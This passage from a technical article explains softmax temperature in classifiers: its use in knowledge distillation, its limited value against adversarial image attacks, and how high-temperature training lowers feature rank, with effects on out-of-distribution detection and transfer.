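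In early experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained without the teacher and 74 when trained on the teacher's soft targets at T = 20. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after they raised the constant added to the logit for "3". The student could have learned about threes only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

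The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With at least 300 units in each of its two hidden layers, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, the best values were between 2.5 and 4. A very small student can't copy everything the teacher has learned, and a lower temperature lets it ignore the teacher's most negative logits, which may be mostly noise.

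Choosing T is still largely trial and error. Frank and Davis (2026) argue in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* that the right value depends on the optimiser and on the teacher's pretraining and fine-tuning, so copying a value from an earlier paper can produce a worse student.

Another approach chooses T separately for each training image. Aizawa and Hayashi (2026), in *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching*, build on a method that divides only the teacher's logits by T. This favours less confident students, although the loss on the true labels works against that. During training, they move T towards the value at which the teacher's softened prediction is closest to the student's current one. At that point,

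$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\text{Cov}(z, v)}{\text{Var}(v)}$$

with each class weighted by the teacher's softened probability. This is the slope of a line fitted to the student's logits against the teacher's. For the logits (3, 0, −3) and (5, 0, −5) the slope is 0.6, so T = 1.7. At exactly that temperature the target would equal the student's own prediction and teach it nothing, but the method takes only a single step towards it every few passes through the data.

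Harder images got higher temperatures and therefore softer targets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was higher than with a fixed temperature for 11 of 13 teacher-student pairs, usually by less than half a point. On ImageNet it rose from 71.7% to 71.9% in a single run. The gains seem modest, as Aizawa and Hayashi say.

### Robustness to attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training at a high temperature to resist such attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke this defence with an attack that uses the logits instead of the probabilities.

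Xuan and colleagues returned to the idea without distillation. They tested their networks with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes repeated small steps in whichever direction raises the loss. The results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training T | No attack | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
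| 50 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The large gains in the PGD column probably reflect a weakness in the attack. The networks were trained at T = 50, but the attack used T = 1. If the logits grew during training to cancel the temperature, a top logit that typically led by 5 after division by 50 led by 250 before it. At T = 1, the other classes then have probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the gradient p − y zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knew this could divide the logits by 50 before applying the softmax.

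Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They found that the attack hardly changed these networks' logits, which they attribute partly to weak gradients and partly to the features ending up about equally far from all the wrong classes, leaving the attack without an obvious target. They also report that the networks don't resist targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen wrong class. This fits the explanation above, since the gradient is close to its maximum size when the chosen class has a probability near zero.

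Two other results are smaller but more believable. On images with ordinary distortions such as noise and blur, T = 10 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 46.5% to 50.7%, about the same gain as on clean images. Xuan and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, and applied the temperature only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% at T = 1 to 49.2% at T = 70, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. PGD was again the only attack tested, so weaker gradients could still explain part of the improvement.

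## High-temperature training and low-rank features

Training a classifier at a very high temperature can make its features vary along far fewer directions with little change in accuracy. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues studied this effect in *Unpacking Softmax*, using image classifiers trained at temperatures of up to 1,000. At high temperatures, the features were better for spotting unfamiliar images but worse for learning new tasks.

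### Counting the directions

The logits of many photographs can form the columns of a table, with one row per class. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build its columns. If every photograph's logits were a multiple of (2, 1, 0), the rank would be 1. If they were mixtures of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the rank would be 2.

In a real network, small irregularities give nearly every such table full rank. Researchers therefore use the numerical rank, which counts only the singular values above a threshold. Singular values measure how strongly the table varies along each of its directions. Masarczyk and colleagues used the default threshold in the machine learning library PyTorch, which is proportional to the largest singular value. For 100,000 ImageNet photographs and standard 32-bit arithmetic, it would be about 1.2% of the largest. A direction can therefore drop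 out of the count without weakening if the largest singular value grows.

Here are some of their results, with the value at T = 1 first and the value at a high temperature second:

| Data and network | Rank of the logits | Layers needed | Probe accuracy lost on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 9 → 9 | 100% → 75% | 10% → 34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 99 → 59 | 100% → 83% | 19% → 50% |
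| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 99 → 27 | 100% → 78% | 5% → 50% |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 947 → 128 | 100% → 78% | 5% → 22% |

(ImageNet-1k is the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-100 uses 100 of them. The high temperature for ImageNet-1k was 1,000.)

The other two columns come from linear probes on every layer. "Layers needed" is how far into the network a probe must be placed to reach 99% of the last layer's accuracy on the training task. A value of 78% means that roughly the last fifth of the layers add almost no accuracy. The final column uses probes trained on a different dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-100 for the ImageNet-1k networks. It gives the drop in accuracy from the best layer to the last, as a share of the best layer's accuracy.

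### From a high temperature to few directions

At T = 1,000, the logits (2, 1, 0) give each animal a probability of about 0.333, and the loss is between 1.097 and 1.100 whichever animal the photograph shows. With K classes, the loss starts close to log K for every image. Since T is fixed, the network can lower the loss only by enlarging its logits. To return to a confidence of 0.67, it would need the logits (2000, 1000, 0). Masarczyk and colleagues found that the logit norm of a ResNet-34 grew much faster at a high temperature than at T = 1.

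A network can enlarge its logits in two ways: by increasing the singular values of each layer's weights, which determine how much the layer amplifies its input along different directions, or by aligning the layers so that each amplifies the same directions as the one before. Suppose that each of eight layers doubles its input along one direction and leaves the others unchanged. If all eight amplify the same direction, the signal along it becomes 2⁸ = 256 times as large, ignoring the nonlinear functions between layers. If the directions don't match, most of this compounding disappears.

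Aligning the layers amplifies only signals along the aligned directions. In the example, a signal along any other direction keeps its original size and ends up at 0.4% of the strongest signal, so a 1% threshold would exclude it from the rank.

Masarczyk and colleagues looked for this alignment in a network with eight hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the 15 strongest directions in each layer's weights with the 15 strongest in its input activations. At T = 1 they found almost no alignment. At a high temperature, the single strongest direction aligned early in training, and two more aligned after about eight passes through the data. The singular values of the activations grew in the same order. After 50 passes, the alignment was still mostly in the strongest few directions.

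The gradients then make the problem harder to undo. For a layer with weights W, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_x \delta(x)\,a(x)^\top$$

where a(x) is the layer's input for photograph x and δ(x) is the gradient with respect to the layer's output before its nonlinear function. Every row of this matrix is a mixture of the inputs a(x). If all the inputs are multiples of (1, 2), so is every row, and the update can't teach the layer to respond to the direction (2, −1). The rank of the gradient can't exceed the rank of the inputs, so features that span few directions lead to updates that span few directions.

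### Why the strongest directions grow fastest

Masarczyk and colleagues observed that the top directions pull ahead, but they didn't prove that this must happen. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, supply some of the missing theory with a simplified network. They treat the features as numbers that training can adjust freely, and multiply them by several weight matrices with no nonlinear functions in between. While the logits are small, and for a special starting arrangement, each singular value a of the logits grows at the relative rate

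$$\frac{1}{a}\frac{da}{dt} \approx a^{\,1-2/N}\,(1-a)$$

where N is the number of matrices multiplied together, including the features. With N = 2 the first factor is 1, so large and small singular values grow at nearly the same rate. With N = 4 it is √a, so a larger singular value grows faster than a smaller one.

The smaller the logits are at the start, the longer this unequal growth lasts. With N = 4, suppose that one singular value starts at twice the size of another:

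| Starting values | Ratio when the larger one reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 15 |
| 0.0002 and 0.0001 | about 100 |

Their main experiments don't vary the temperature. In this model, though, raising T tenfold has the same effect as starting with scaled logits a tenth of the size, except that it also changes the speed of training. The equation therefore predicts that a higher temperature lets the strongest directions get further ahead of the others, as Masarczyk and colleagues saw.

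### Neural collapse predicts a higher rank

The low ranks were a surprise because of an earlier discovery about how trained classifiers arrange their features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that kept training after they had classified every training image correctly. They found four changes, which they called neural collapse:

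1. The features of all images in a class converge to the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. Each class's weights in the last layer point the same way as its average features.
4. The network picks the class whose average is nearest to the features of the image.

For three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane. For four, they form a regular tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. In general, K classes need K − 1 dimensions, because the averages sum to zero, so the others determine the last one. This shape is called a simplex, and it gives the logits a rank of K − 1.

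At T = 1, the ResNets in the first table matched this prediction exactly with 10 and 100 classes, and ResNet-50 came close with 1,000. ResNet-34 reached a rank of only 512 on ImageNet-1k because it has 512 features. So in neural collapse, the variation within each class collapses, but the features still use as many directions as they need to keep the classes equally far apart.

High-temperature training produced far lower ranks, a tendency Masarczyk and colleagues call rank-deficit bias. It also differs from neural collapse in its timing, since it began early in training and most of their networks never classified every training image correctly. None of the networks met all the conditions for neural collapse.

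Small initial logits alone aren't enough to cause a rank deficit. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025), Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis proved that their simplified network always reaches neural collapse from small initial logits if it has only two matrices. Their later paper shows that with more matrices, neural collapse is unstable while the logits are small, and training can settle on a lower rank instead. The effect of a high temperature therefore seems to depend on the network's depth.

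### How ten classes fit into two dimensions

A network can tell 100 classes apart with logits of rank 27 because the softmax is nonlinear and can turn a low-rank matrix of logits into a full-rank matrix of probabilities.

Put ten classes at equal distances around a circle, like numbers on a clock. Let the logit of each class be s times the cosine of the angle between that class and the photograph's true class, where s is the size of the logits after division by T. These logits have rank 2 whatever the value of s. The true class always has the largest logit, but its neighbours on the circle are close behind, at 0.81s. In the simplex, by contrast, all nine wrong classes have a logit of −0.11s. The table compares the two arrangements, and counts how many singular values of the circle's probabilities exceed 1% of the largest:

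| s | Confidence, circle | Rank of the probabilities, circle | Confidence, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 10 | 1.00 |

Enlarging the logits raises the rank of the probabilities from 3 to 10, although the logits still have rank 2. Masarczyk and colleagues also saw this in training, where the rank of the probabilities rose quickly when the logit norm grew, while the rank of the logits stayed low.

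They also prove that rank 2 is enough for any number of classes. They place the classes at random points on a circle and use the cosines between them as logits. Each class's cosine with itself is 1, and with probability 1, its cosine with any other class is smaller. Multiplying the logits by a large enough number therefore brings the probability of the true class arbitrarily close to 1. As the multiplier grows, the table of probabilities approaches the identity matrix, which has full rank, so the table already has full rank at some finite multiplier.

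Rank 1 isn't enough for more than two classes. Each photograph's logits would then be a fixed list u multiplied by a single number v. If v is positive, the class with the largest entry in u wins, and if v is negative, the class with the smallest entry wins. No other class can ever come first. (Adding a constant to each class's logit would help, but it would count as a second direction.)

The trained networks stayed far above rank 2, which may be partly because two dimensions leave little room between classes. With 100 classes evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the logits would have to be 97 times as large as with ten classes to give the true class the same lead over its neighbours.

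### When fewer directions make a larger lead

In the circle arrangement, neighbouring classes score nearly as high as the true class, so most of the logits' size does not add to the true class's lead. With ten classes and logits of the same overall size, the true class's lead over the next-highest class is 12 times larger in the simplex than in the circle. This raises the question of why training would ever favour the circle.

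Garrod and colleagues point out that a low-rank network gets larger logits from weights of the same size. Fix the size of each matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, at 1. If a matrix spreads its strength evenly over r directions, each singular value is 1/√r. Multiplying N such matrices, all lined up, gives logits of size

$$r^{-(N-1)/2}$$

With five matrices, this is 1/81 for the simplex, where r = 9, and 1/4 for the circle, where r = 2. The circle's logits are about 20 times as large, which more than offsets its smaller lead. With four matrices they are only 9.5 times as large, so the simplex does better than the circle, though some other lower-rank arrangement still does better than the simplex. As the number of matrices goes to infinity, the evenly spaced circle becomes the best arrangement, at least among those in which every class has equally long features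 and the logits meet a symmetry condition.

Penalties on large weights also favor low-rank features. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating show that neural collapse is generally not the best solution for deep models trained with such a penalty.

Width counteracts the tendency of depth to lower the rank of the logits. In very wide networks with random starting weights, the first training steps push the logits towards the simplex, which may explain why neural collapse is so common in practice. Garrod and colleagues tested the predicted effects of depth and width by adding fully connected layers to the end of a ResNet-20. Adding more layers lowered the rank of the logits on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and making the layers wider generally raised it.

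Among 45 of these networks trained on MNIST, lower rank generally went with lower test accuracy, so accuracy can stay high at low rank but doesn't always. When classes lie on a circle, as in the example, neighbouring classes are close together, and a small error in the features is enough to make the network mistake one for the other.

### Why detection improves

Masarczyk and colleagues tested detection with NECO (neural collapse-based out-of-distribution detection), a method that Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, had designed to exploit neural collapse. Unlike ODIN, it uses the features. It first finds the few directions along which the features of the training images vary most. The score of a new image is the share of its features' length that lies along those directions:

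$$\text{NECO}(x) = \frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}$$

P projects the features onto the chosen directions. Suppose a network has two features and the training images vary mainly in the second. A cat photograph with features (1, 2) scores 2/2.24 = 0.89, while a truck with features (2, 0.5) scores 0.5/2.06 = 0.24. A threshold between these scores would reject the truck.

The method works if unfamiliar images have features at right angles to those of the training classes. Ben Ammar and colleagues measured the angle between the average features of each class and those of the unfamiliar images, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the angles were close to 90 degrees. A plausible reason is that a network mainly amplifies the patterns that distinguish its training classes, and an unfamiliar image contains few of them.

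If high-temperature training concentrates the familiar classes on fewer directions, more of an unfamiliar image's features should fall outside them. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the angles did move closer to 90 degrees at high temperatures, and that detection improved:

| Network | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 77.0% |
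| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 76.4% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 77.8% | 87.5% |

AUROC here is the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

The gains for the ResNets are large, but the resulting detectors are still poor. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the ResNet-18 trained at a high temperature wrongly accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90% at T = 1. The vision transformer, pretrained on a much larger set of images, did far better at T = 1 than either ResNet did at a high temperature. Detectors like NECO should also benefit most from concentrated features, so these results don't show that other kinds would improve.

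### Why transfer gets worse

A probe for a new task needs the new images' features to differ from one another. NECO needs nearly the opposite, that all the new images have little activity along the main directions. Across a range of networks, Masarczyk and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar data worsened roughly linearly as probe accuracy on that data improved. They call this a fundamental trade-off that temperature controls.

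One way around it might be to run NECO on the last layer and train probes on an earlier one. The accuracy loss in the first table is relative to the best layer of the same network, so an earlier layer still holds more of the useful information. However, this loss doesn't measure whether that earlier layer is as good as the best layer of a network trained at T = 1.

It is tempting to blame the low rank for the poor transfer, but the timing doesn't fit. These are the results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 at four temperatures:

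| T | Rank of the logits | Layers needed | Probe accuracy lost on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100% | 12% |
| 10 | 99 | 91% | 37% |
| 100 | 90 | 72% | 49% |
| 200 | 61 | 72% | 50% |

Most of the damage to transfer had already happened at T = 10, before the rank fell at all. From T = 100 to T = 200 the rank fell by a third and transfer hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the rank was 9 at every temperature, yet transfer still got worse.

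The rank of the logits probably doesn't measure what matters for transfer. It can't exceed the number of classes, and it mostly reflects how the classes differ. A network can keep all 99 directions between 100 classes and still discard the differences between images of the same class, as it does in neural collapse. Kornblith and colleagues' measure of class separation captures the loss of these within-class differences, and it also rose with temperature. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) likewise found several settings in which more collapse on the training images was associated with worse transfer, and even with worse accuracy on new images from the same source.

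Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the probes. A weak direction still holds information, but a probe needs large weights to use it, and these probes were trained with a penalty on large weights and for only 50 passes through the data.

The row for T = 10 matters most for choosing a training temperature. It suggests that the temperatures at which Xuan and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-100 already make the last layer's features less useful for other tasks, even though the rank of the logits doesn't indicate this.

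### Is temperature the cause?

VGG-19, an older type of network, had a low rank even at T = 1. Its logits on CIFAR-100 had a rank of 74, and the last 47% of its layers added almost nothing. Raising T to 100 lowered the rank to 45 but did not change the number of layers needed or the loss in transfer.

Masarczyk and colleagues attribute this to the size of the logits before training, which was orders of magnitude smaller in VGG-19 than in the ResNets. Small logits act like a high temperature. When they trained VGG-19 at a lower temperature, chosen to match the initial logit norm of a ResNet-18, its later layers contributed more. But the two networks still learned different features, so the initial logit norm can't predict the outcome across different architectures.

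Garrod and colleagues suggest another possible reason. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and VGG networks don't. VGG networks showed the weakest collapse in the 2020 experiments on neural collapse, so skip connections may help preserve the rank, whatever the size of the logits.

The best evidence that logit norm matters comes from Masarczyk and colleagues, who trained the same network with eight hidden layers from starting weights of various sizes. Smaller starting weights produced smaller initial logits and, after training, features of lower rank, in a nearly linear relationship. When the researchers adjusted T so that all the networks started with the same logit norm, the final ranks were almost identical.

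A high temperature could imitate the effect of small starting weights, but a low temperature couldn't fully cancel it. In a deep network, very small weights reduce the rank of the features before training begins, which makes the gradients low-rank too.

Other design choices change the logit norm. Wider layers tend to produce larger activations and so act like a lower temperature. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, prevented the collapse even when the initial logits were small. A 2026 version of *Unpacking Softmax* replaces "Temperature" in its subtitle with "Logits Norm", which better reflects these results.

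The learning rate may explain part of the effect. Outside ImageNet, the networks trained at high temperatures used the same learning rate as those at T = 1, so at T = 100 Agarwala and colleagues' effective learning rate, η/T², was 10,000 times smaller. The ImageNet runs are better evidence because Masarczyk and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and training length for them, and the rank still fell sharply.

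The effect was much weaker with a squared-error loss applied to the softmax probabilities. The rank of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 fell only from 99 to 95, and the transfer loss rose from 10% to 20%. Masarczyk and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings reduced the difference. All their experiments kept T fixed throughout training, so it is unclear whether starting with a high temperature and then lowering it would avoid the damage.

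### Contrastive and language models

No other group appears to have repeated the temperature experiments on ordinary image classifiers. In contrastive learning, a higher temperature can instead increase the rank of the features. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) used a contrastive loss with class labels on CIFAR-100. Raising T from 0.05 to 0.7 increased the effective rank, a smoother measure of how many directions the features use, from 16 to 26, and increased probe accuracy from 24% to 32%.

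The two results are compatible. A contrastive network usually can't cancel a high temperature, so the chain of events that starts with growing logits doesn't begin. Dinu, Barrett and colleagues reported in 2025 that the training temperature also affects how many dimensions text embeddings use. (An embedding is a list of features that represents a whole text.)

Language models can't reach the rank that neural collapse predicts. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand features, and the rank of its logits can't exceed the number of features, ignoring any bias terms. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, nevertheless found that the properties of neural collapse developed in 230 small language models as their predictions improved.

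A low rank may limit language models less than it seems to. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random last layer can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. As with the ten classes on a circle, the logits need far fewer directions than there are tokens.

Numerical rank can make a model look simpler than it is. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examined the last layer of language models, which turns features into logits. The layer's weakest directions, which a numerical rank might leave out, carried a large share of the difference between the leading candidates for the next token. Their outsized effect on the probabilities faded when a higher temperature flattened the predictions.

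In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the OLMo and Pythia language models, which have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The effective rank of their features fell rapidly at the start of pretraining, rose substantially, and later fell again. The rise shows that a low rank early in training need not be permanent, even though it restricts the gradients. Li and colleagues didn't study temperature, so small initial logits are only one possible cause of the first fall. Training the same language model at several temperatures would test that explanation directly.
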